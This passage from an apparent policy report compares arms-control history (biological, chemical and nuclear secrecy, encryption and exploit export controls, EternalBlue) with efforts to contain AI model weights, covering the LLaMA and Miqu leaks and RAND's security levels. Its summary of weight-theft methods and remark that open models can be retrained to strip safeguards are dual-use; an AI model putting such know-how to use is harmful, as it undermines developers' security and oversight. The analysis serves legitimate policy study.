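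On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. In his speech, which the US government published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he based his technical argument on a comparison with chemicals. The ingredients of chemical weapons have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them, and these plants need recognizable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind is therefore suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said it changed often. His government had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give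 accurate or complete information. Inspectors might also learn companies' trade secrets and details of American defenses against germs.

The collapse also had political causes. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger report that an official close to the talks said the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol, and that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said the previous administration would have embraced it. Ward thinks the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because Iran and others were demanding an end to export controls and Russia was trying to weaken the treaty's central ban. He and Mahley agree that verification was extremely difficult, but a different American government might have accepted an imperfect system. The collapse therefore doesn't prove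 that biology made every useful form of inspection impossible.

Governments have not resumed negotiations on a protocol of this kind, and Dando and Whitby conclude that two decades have been wasted. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States later said that many of the obstacles of 2001 remained and might have grown. A working group has compliance and verification on its agenda. After its August session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

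### Silos, fermenters and data centers

States have managed to limit some weapons that have civilian counterparts, but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why by classifying 24 military technologies on two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

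If a technology is hard to distinguish, other states need closer inspection to detect cheating. If it is highly integrated, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state can often cope with one of these problems, but when it faces both, the inspections needed to detect cheating would reveal more than it can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone. They place five technologies in it, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. The BWC is the only arms control agreement they found there, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify it properly.

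A technology can move out of the difficult categories, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked for extensive inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the larger space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation made it possible to agree on limits without inspections. Better satellites also helped, but in a 1971 estimate that they cite, American intelligence analysts based their confidence on the visible differences between the rockets.

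The table compares a silo with a fermenter and with a data center that trains or runs AI models.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is the technology? | What might inspectors learn beyond compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, from the structure and its location | Little, since long-range rockets have few uses | Little about other forces |
| Fermenter | No, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon agent | Widely in medicine, food and industry | Production methods and other trade secrets |
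| AI data center | They can see the building but not the purpose of the computation | Widely in business, and increasingly in armed forces | Model designs, customers' data, and military or intelligence work |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Data centers are large physical installations, however, so *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places them somewhere between silos and fermenters. An outsider can find a large data center by its power supply and cooling equipment, whereas a room with a few fermenters attracts no attention. But finding the building does not reveal whether a bank or an army is using its chips.

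However, an AI treaty need not depend on that distinction. A limit on the size of all training runs would apply to the bank and the army alike, so inspectors would only have to determine how much computing a run used. The 1946 plan avoided arguments about intent in the same way, by making any national uranium mine a violation. Such a rule would also restrict civilian work, a drawback that grows as AI becomes more useful to the economy. It would not solve the problem of integration either, because inspectors who measure a training run could still learn how a company trains its models.

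Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states facing a dead zone regulate behavior instead of capabilities. The Geneva Protocol did this for germs and gas by banning their use in war, which is fairly easy to observe. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this approach lets others respond only after the damage is done.

### Smallpox without a sample

Smallpox is the clearest case of states trying to control something self-replicating by limiting who held it. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of the variola virus, which causes it, or sent them to two authorized repositories. These are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. For a while, this gave the two governments a near-monopoly, apart from any samples that others had hidden or forgotten.

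In the early 1990s scientists sequenced the virus and published its genome, the list of about 186,000 DNA letters that specifies it. As plain text, it fits in a file of under 200 kilobytes, which anyone can copy. This did not seem to threaten the monopoly at the time, because nobody could build such a large virus from its sequence.

*Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018) showed that a close relative of the smallpox virus could be made from synthetic DNA. The researchers wanted to test horsepox virus as the basis for a safer smallpox vaccine, but the virus may be extinct and they could not get the only known specimen, so they worked from its published sequence. They produced live virus in cultured cells, and its genome, about 212,000 letters long, matched the synthetic DNA they had used.

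The horsepox synthesis cost about $100,000 and took around six months, much of it spent waiting for a company to make the DNA, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If he is right, the experiment did little for medicine while showing others how to make variola, the related and far more dangerous virus that causes smallpox. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says that many molecular biologists could carry out the procedure and that it would probably work for variola.

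Holding the physical stock therefore no longer determines who can have the virus. Inspectors could count every vial in Atlanta and Koltsovo and find none missing while a third party assembled variola elsewhere. In response, governments and DNA companies have paid more attention to screening, in which a company checks each order for dangerous sequences before making it. This shifts control from the virus to the industry that can turn a sequence into DNA, much as AI proposals focus on chips because files are so hard to control.

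The WHO also bars laboratories other than the two repositories from holding more than 20 percent of the variola genome as DNA. The rule limits how much of the genome a laboratory has, not how many copies of a fragment it makes. This makes sense for something that can be copied, because even a million copies of the same fifth of the genome do not make a virus.

A published genome is less useful to a thief than a file of model weights, because the weights are already the finished product. Someone with the variola sequence still has to obtain DNA, which a company that screens orders may refuse to supply, and then turn it into a virus without becoming infected.

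### Destroying chemicals that do not multiply

Chemical weapons are also hard to tell from civilian products, but the treaty that bans them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has inspectors. It entered into force in 1997. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all of it. The United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023.

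The treaty bans toxic chemicals by purpose, as the BWC does with biological agents, so a new nerve agent made as a weapon is illegal even if it isn't listed. The treaty also lists known agents and ingredients, and these lists determine what companies must report and where inspectors go. Each state may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed agents for research, medicine and protection.

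Stockpile logic works for chemical weapons because, like missiles, they do not multiply. A state that hides ten tonnes of nerve agent must acquire ingredients and run a factory to make more, which may attract attention.

Mahley's point about the limited number of recognizable plants probably explains the difference between the chemical and biological cases better than Vaynman and Volpe's categories do. They class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as integrated, yet they describe both kinds of weapons as confined to specialized military units, with large civilian industries around them. They also note that chemical companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets, which suggests that negotiators can manage a good deal of civilian integration if inspectors know which plants to visit.

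The OPCW could confirm only that states had destroyed what they declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. A small hidden stockpile can still kill people, but it stays small, and destroying the 72,000 declared tonnes greatly reduced what states could do with chemical weapons.

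### What carries over to copyable things

A ban on the existence of a weapon applies however many copies there are. The BWC forbids even a single weapons culture, and a treaty could forbid a particular kind of AI model in the same way. A treaty could also ban running any model for a particular purpose, such as designing a weapon. That rule would also apply to any number of copies, even after a developer had released a model's weights openly, when a ban on possession would come too late. A cap on quantity would not work for AI models, because anyone allowed to keep one copy can make more.

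These are reasons to think that such bans would be coherent, but they don't show that anyone could enforce them. The main obstacle to enforcing a ban based on purpose is proving what the purpose is. Bijl and colleagues suggest assessing how a facility behaves instead of trying to determine what its owner intends. They would score it from 1 to 4 on each of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and could then average the scores. A site that held a dangerous agent without a good reason, kept poor records and refused audits would score badly, which could justify investigating it without accusing it of making weapons.

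Averaging can hide a high technical risk. A facility with the worst score for technical risk and the best for everything else would average 1.75, close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful but somewhat careless. A well-run weapons program with good records might score better than an honest but disorganized university. The general approach could still be useful for AI, because inspectors can check whether a company keeps records and controls access to a model more easily than they can determine what the company plans to do.

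Germs also differ from weights in ways that make them easier to control. To turn a seed culture into a weapon, its owner has to grow it, keep it potent in storage and spread it over a target, and each step takes skill and equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in the 1990s, and MIT Technology Review reports that technical problems made its attacks ineffective. The work involved also gives outsiders some chance of noticing a program and gives the treaty some practical force even without inspectors. The nearest equivalent for a model is the need for chips, but a state may already have plenty for ordinary business.

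Yet the physical demands of making germ weapons did not stop the Soviet Union. It signed the BWC in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In those same years it was building a secret program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Sverdlovsk had done offensive work.

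Russia's proposals in the protocol talks would have closed off both of these sources of information. Ward reports that its delegates opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, and went back to the story about the meat. Under an unverified ban, a very large program had run for well over a decade, and outsiders learned about it mainly through an accident and a defector. A government that kept a forbidden AI model would need to tell far fewer people, and running the model would not cause an outbreak to investigate.

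## Attempts to control designs, code and exploits, 1946 to 2018

Since 1946, governments have tried to keep bomb designs, encryption programs and hacking tools away from rivals. Like AI model weights, all of these can be copied, and they can be sent as text or computer files.

### Secret from birth

The consultants who planned international control of uranium in 1946 expected secrecy to gain little time, but the US Congress relied on it anyway. In August 1946, while the UN was still discussing the Baruch Plan, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, unless the government has released it. Unlike an ordinary government document, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone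 thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. It came too late to keep the design of the Nagasaki bomb from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it.

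The government tested the rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for a small political magazine, *The Progressive*. An editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check the facts, and the government sued to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, a worse outcome than wrongly restricting the press for a time.

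Weapons scientists disagreed about the danger. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the physicist Hans Bethe supported the ban, while Ray Kidder, a weapons designer, became the magazine's main witness. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No higher court ever decided whether the born secret rule is constitutional.

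The lawsuit also drew attention to what the government wanted to hide and effectively confirmed some of Morland's guesses. While the case was a popular cause, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

Publication seems to have done less harm than Warren feared. Since 1979 only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2017, have announced hydrogen bomb tests, and many experts doubt that India's fully worked. A government that read Morland's article still had to get the nuclear material and learn to build the atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

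### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that a design is not enough to build a bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and usually pass on in person. Most people know how to ride a bicycle, for example, but could not teach it in a letter.

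The founders of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, underestimated how much practical work the bombs would take. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that roughly six theorists could solve the design problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. Much of their work was engineering, such as casting explosives precisely and refining metals that few people had ever handled.

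Countries that already had a design also struggled. Soviet scientists copying the Nagasaki bomb from Fuchs's material still needed four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years and its builders had to change the design along the way. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a tested design, but Pakistan took several years to master implosion, which means squeezing the bomb's core evenly with explosives. Iraq bought suitable furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but lacked skilled people. By 1991 it had not tested a complete implosion system.

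MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. The countries in their comparison also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the American designers who told them that experience was indispensable also opposed a nuclear test ban and used the need for experience as an argument against it.

An American experiment suggests that designing a nuclear weapon may not be the hard part. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory, in the 1960s, asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they did not have to build it, and building caused most of the trouble in the Soviet, British and Iraqi programs.

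The argument fits hydrogen bombs less well. By the dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, the United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that unwritten skill matters more for the first atomic bomb than for the step after it. If they are right, Morland's article could have saved more time than a diagram of an atomic bomb, but only for a country that already had atomic bombs.

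### How much skill a copied model needs

Tacit knowledge protects model weights much less than it protects bomb designs. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which includes whatever people can store and copy in computer files. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skill into machines, because a programmer can't write down rules that nobody knows how to state. Training gets around part of this barrier because the model learns from examples, without anyone stating the rules, and the resulting skill is stored in a file that anyone can copy.

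A stolen model that writes software can do so as soon as it runs, whereas a thief who steals a bomb design still has to learn how to cast explosives. Getting the model to run takes chips and engineers, and it may depend on unusual software that was not stolen with it. But free programs now handle much of this work for common kinds of model, and companies that run open-weight models do it every day. Iraq's engineers, by contrast, had bought equipment that few people outside a weapons program knew how to use for their purpose.

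The developer's experience matters more for training the next model. Its staff have seen many training runs fail and learned which changes are worth trying, and most of that knowledge is not in the weights. Someone who steals a model can use it and may be able to modify it, but may not be able to train a better one. Tacit knowledge therefore does more to support limits on training than limits on copying.

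Skills that nobody has written down also disappear if nobody practices them. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if states stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the people who knew how would die, and their successors would partly have to reinvent the bomb, although they would know it was possible. Model weights would not be lost this way, because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

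### Encryption software, 1976 to 2000

An encryption program resembles a model more closely than a bomb design does, because the file is the working product. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed encryption as a munition and required exporters to get a State Department license for each product and customer. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that a main purpose of the controls was "to delay the spread" of strong encryption. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages for as long as it could.

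Until the 1970s, nearly all customers for encryption were governments. Then academics and companies began to publish their own methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sought a rule for cryptography like the born secret rule. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call this effort a dramatic failure. The NSA had hoped a committee would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers could voluntarily show the agency their papers.

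The government had more success with export licenses, which affected even the American market. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and it was expensive to make one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for export. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the time needed. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 2¹⁶ months, or about 5,500 years, so the limit greatly affected what an eavesdropper could read.

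In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. It soon spread over the internet to people abroad, who could download it despite the rules. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop publication.

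Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, a paper about it, or even instructions in English. He sued in 1995. The following year a judge ruled that source code is a form of speech, and the government moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. The new rules required a license to export code on a floppy disk but not the same code printed in a book.

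In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, as economists use graphs, and that officials could not require a license for it without clear criteria, deadlines and court review. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the new hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2003 a judge dismissed the rest of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code.

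These rulings protect model weights less clearly than source code. The Ninth Circuit judges relied on the fact that people read source code. They left open the status of object code, which computers run and few people can read, and weights are even harder to read. A court could therefore accept source code as speech and still uphold a control on weights, such as the one the United States issued in January 2025.

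In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export most mass-market encryption after a single review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified officials. By then the controls had little chance of keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it, because foreign companies already sold hundreds of encryption products (Schneier 1999, *International Cryptography*).

Diffie and Landau nonetheless judge the controls remarkably effective at reducing the use of encryption, both abroad and in the United States. Most people use whatever security comes with their computer, and a few large companies decided what to include. Controls on AI companies could similarly affect what most customers use, even if a determined minority obtained the same capability elsewhere. That would help against widespread misuse by ordinary users, but not against a government or a capable criminal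 group.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

In the early 2010s, journalists and activists found that European companies were selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, responded in December 2013 by adding tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. It defined this software as programs that evade a computer's defenses to take or change data or make the computer run someone else's instructions.

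The states controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They tried to leave out the software itself, because otherwise a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border would have been exporting a controlled item. The control on technical knowledge alarmed security researchers. To show a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Explaining the exploit to an engineer in another country could count as exporting controlled technology. Companies also feared that they would need licenses to discuss attacks with their own foreign staff.

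In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the change. It withdrew them after receiving more than 200 comments, many of them hostile. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command and control an intrusion.

The researchers objected because the same object can serve both attack and defense, which also makes biological weapons hard to ban. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* quotes a description of many cyber weapons as things that "may not be weapons unless used in a specific way". The 2017 exemptions, like the ban on biological weapons, depend on purpose.

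Licensing gave governments some power over companies that sold hacking tools openly. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked a broad export license held by the surveillance company Hacking Team. But in July 2015 an intruder had broken into the company and published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code and several exploits for unpatched flaws. Within days, criminals were using some of the exploits, which export licensing could not control.

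### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The most damaging leak of this kind came from the US National Security Agency. Its EternalBlue exploit used a flaw in how Windows computers share files to let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

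In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish parts of a collection of NSA tools it had obtained. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the tools, on April 14. On May 12, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. A British researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before it ran.

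WannaCry appeared 28 days after the exploit became public, and the United States blamed North Korea for it that December. The attackers did not need the NSA's budget or its skill at finding flaws. The NSA still had its copy of the exploit after the theft, but other people's actions had destroyed most of that copy's value. A developer whose model was stolen would likewise still have the model.

Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, so the victims were mostly people who had not installed it. Suppose a million computers have a flaw and their owners fix half of those remaining each month. After six months about 16,000 are still vulnerable, and after a year about 240. Real owners are less consistent, and Russian military hackers still used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack that June. But each patched computer is one fewer that any copy of the exploit can attack, including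 copies that nobody has found.

Patching is an unusual form of disarmament because it works without counting or finding the weapons. A government that wants to make an exploit useless to its rivals can report the flaw to the software's maker. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use, whose rules it published in November 2017.

Model weights have no equivalent of a patch. A developer can change its own copy of a model or stop offering it to customers, but a stolen copy goes on working. Defenders can fix particular weaknesses that the model might exploit, such as software flaws, but the thief can then use the model to look for others. Repairs will reduce the harm if few serious flaws remain to be found or if defenders have better models. They don't affect the model's ability to do other tasks.

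Using an exploit also puts it at risk, because the target may record the attack, identify the flaw and tell the software's maker. A state with a valuable exploit therefore has a reason to use it sparingly. Running a model on guarded computers does not expose its weights, so the owner has no such reason to limit its use. In this respect, exploits resemble missiles more than weights do, because firing a missile removes it from the stockpile.

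### Why states have not limited cyber weapons

No treaty limits how many exploits a state may hold. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, give four reasons. States cannot measure each other's strength, because nobody can count weapons that their owners could regenerate indefinitely, and many of those weapons work only against a particular target. They cannot predict what new techniques will do. Checking compliance would mean opening all government networks to foreign inspectors, since people can write malicious software almost anywhere. Spying on those networks instead could look like preparation for an attack. Finally, a state that detected a violation would have to prove who was responsible and choose a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event. The United States, for example, accused North Korea of the WannaCry attack seven months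 after it happened.

Technical obstacles may not be the only reason there is no cyber arms control treaty. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports researcher Pleil's view that states currently lack the will to establish such limits. States that get valuable intelligence from hacking have little wish to stop.

Strength is easier to measure in AI than in cyber weapons. Many exploits work on only one system, whereas a capable model is useful for many tasks, and outsiders can test models and estimate how many chips a state has to run them on. A limit on training might also be easier to inspect, because a few people with laptops can write an exploit but cannot train a leading model. Inspectors looking for copies of finished weights would face the same problem as inspectors looking for exploits.

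States have agreed on some rules for using cyber weapons. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. The same year, the United States and China each promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Both rules limit use rather than possession, like the ban on using germs in war that preceded the ban on having them. Neither rule requires counting exploits, but neither has an inspector, and governments have repeatedly accused one another of breaking them.

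### How much time secrecy bought

Secrecy worked longest where few people held the information and other countries could not easily work it out. American designers found the basic method for a hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the public had no full account of it until 1979. But the secret lasted only a few years for governments with large weapons programs, and by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs. Guarding model weights has the same limitation, since a rival with enough chips and skilled people can train its own model instead of stealing one.

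No government recovered a design, program or exploit once someone had published it. The effect of publication depended on what else people needed to use what was published. Morland's readers had no plutonium for a bomb, so publication changed little. PGP required only a computer, but most people never installed it. The makers of WannaCry also needed only a computer, and they had many victims within a month of the exploit's publication. Published model weights would fall between the bomb design and the exploit in what they require, because the largest models need many expensive chips, while smaller ones run on equipment that millions of people own.

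A delay can still be useful. Warren wrote in 1979 that at some times in history, time itself may be very important. Microsoft released its patch two months before WannaCry, which protected everyone who updated their computers in that time. If a developer kept a dangerous model's weights from leaking for a year, software companies would have that year to fix flaws the model could find, and DNA companies would have it to improve their screening.

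## Leaks, thefts and open releases of model weights, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, developers have tried to delay the spread of model weights by publishing models in stages, giving the files only to approved users, or keeping the files to themselves. Failures of these efforts differ in ways that matter for a treaty, although news reports often call them all leaks. Strictly speaking, a leak happens when someone the developer trusted with the file passes it on. In a theft, someone takes a copy that the developer never gave them. In an authorized release, the developer chooses to publish the file. Unauthorized access means an outsider uses a model on the computers that host it, without getting the file.

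### GPT-2 and the first delayed release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, or about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights immediately, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it looked for signs of misuse and let some outside researchers study the larger versions.

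In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it by following OpenAI's description, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone could download the file, and OpenAI did not try to recall it.

OpenAI's staged release held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months, or six if the students' version counts. The students retrained the model rather than stealing it. They could do so because training it was cheap, whereas a leading model today costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It is hard to say how much good the delay did, because GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

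### Two leaks from trusted users

Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading them through BitTorrent. Everyone who downloads a file with BitTorrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

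Meta tried to stop the spread by sending takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or software for downloading them, and some copies and links disappeared. But people who already had the files kept sharing them. Within days, a programmer released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. That July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

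In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People who tested it suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. On January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He suggested in a comment on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but did not publicly demand that the model be removed.

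The Miqu file was a compressed version of a Mistral model that used fewer bits per weight than the original. It kept most of the original's ability, but an inspector who searched for exact matches with Mistral's own file would have missed it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as at least one clear case, and perhaps two, of a leading model leaking irretrievably. The Mistral case is probably the less certain one, since Mensch called the model old.

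Both leaks began with a copy that the developer had handed over, and each additional holder adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 10 holders independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the file in a given year, the risk of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent. With 100 holders, it is about 63 percent. A cap on the number of holders could therefore delay the first leak, but it would be useless afterward.

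### The American decision to wait

The US government was then considering whether to restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out a study called for by President Biden's October 2023 executive order and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

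NTIA tried to judge the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It recommended that the government collect evidence, agree on warning signs and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also described the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see what they do. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral had published through BitTorrent. LLaMA had leaked through BitTorrent too, so a model's presence there does not show whether its developer approved the release.

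Waiting for evidence that a model is dangerous is risky because nobody can undo a release, and a new restriction can affect only later models. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released models with the capabilities in question. Its recommendation that the government measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones partly addresses this problem, because a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model gives some warning before open models acquire it.

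American policy then moved toward encouraging open release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July called for support for open-weight models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still tests them, including GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come after publication. A purely American restriction would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model.

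### RAND's five levels of security

Developers that keep their weights closed have to protect them from theft. In its study, RAND tried to work out how much protection is enough against different attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also reviewed published accounts of real attacks.

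RAND used these sources to list 38 ways to steal weights. It included a method if someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. The methods range from guessing passwords and exploiting old software to bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing a building by force. An attacker might also look for a forgotten copy with weaker protection than the main one.

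RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. For each class, it scored from 1 to 5 the estimated likelihood that a single operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, which consist largely of state agencies. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the protection needed against one class and includes the measures of all lower levels.

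| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
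| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage without any outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

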